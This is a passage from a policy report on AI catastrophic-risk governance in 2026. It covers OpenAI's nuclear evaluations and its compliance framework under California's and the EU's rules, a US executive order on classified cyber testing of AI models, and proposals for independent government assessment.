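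OpenAI had good reason to stop giving its nuclear scores the same role as its biology scores, since it had never shown that the nuclear scores tracked the danger. It had less reason to stop publishing them, because it already owns 309 nuclear questions and could run them on a new model at very little cost. A sudden rise on the expert set would not prove anything about weapons, but the government could use it to decide which model to examine next. Outsiders cannot notice such a rise unless OpenAI publishes scores regularly.

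### Legal duties in Europe and California

Since 2025, laws have begun to require some of what companies used to do voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its safety policy.

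The California act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Those risks include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that follow it must assess four risks: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

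Both sets of rules let developers choose their own tests and thresholds but require them to explain those choices. OpenAI, for example, says it documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the conditions under which that justification might fail. The requirement to explain makes it easier to hold a company to its promises, but a company with a weak threshold can comply with the rules by following that threshold.

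The legal definition of serious harm is much broader than OpenAI's own. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For its legal duties, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. A radiological attack could easily meet the legal threshold without meeting the framework's.

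OpenAI's governance framework doesn't fully close this gap. It names nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers and sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. The lowest tier covers models that provide little advantage over public information or minor help to experts. The middle tier covers known biological or chemical threats, and the highest covers new threats, with biological agents as its examples. A model that gave a novice substantial help with a radiological weapon would not clearly fit any tier. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models for these risks.

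### US federal policy

Federal policy in 2026 has concentrated on cyberattacks. EO 14409, which President Trump signed in June, creates a classified process for measuring AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the models go to the first trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the benchmarking does not cover CBRN knowledge.

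The order still matters for nuclear testing because it sets up the kind of classified examination that companies say they cannot run themselves. A nuclear version would need the Energy Department's specialists, and it could apply to every leading developer on the same terms. Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA covered only Anthropic and became vulnerable when the company fell out with the government.

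Such a test would also have the order's weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official writes and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. In nuclear work, the obvious assessors would be the weapons laboratories, which have the expertise but would not be entirely independent because they also use the companies' models.

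The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in November 2026 on its own test of chatbots. This gives Congress a source of evidence outside both the companies and the security agencies.
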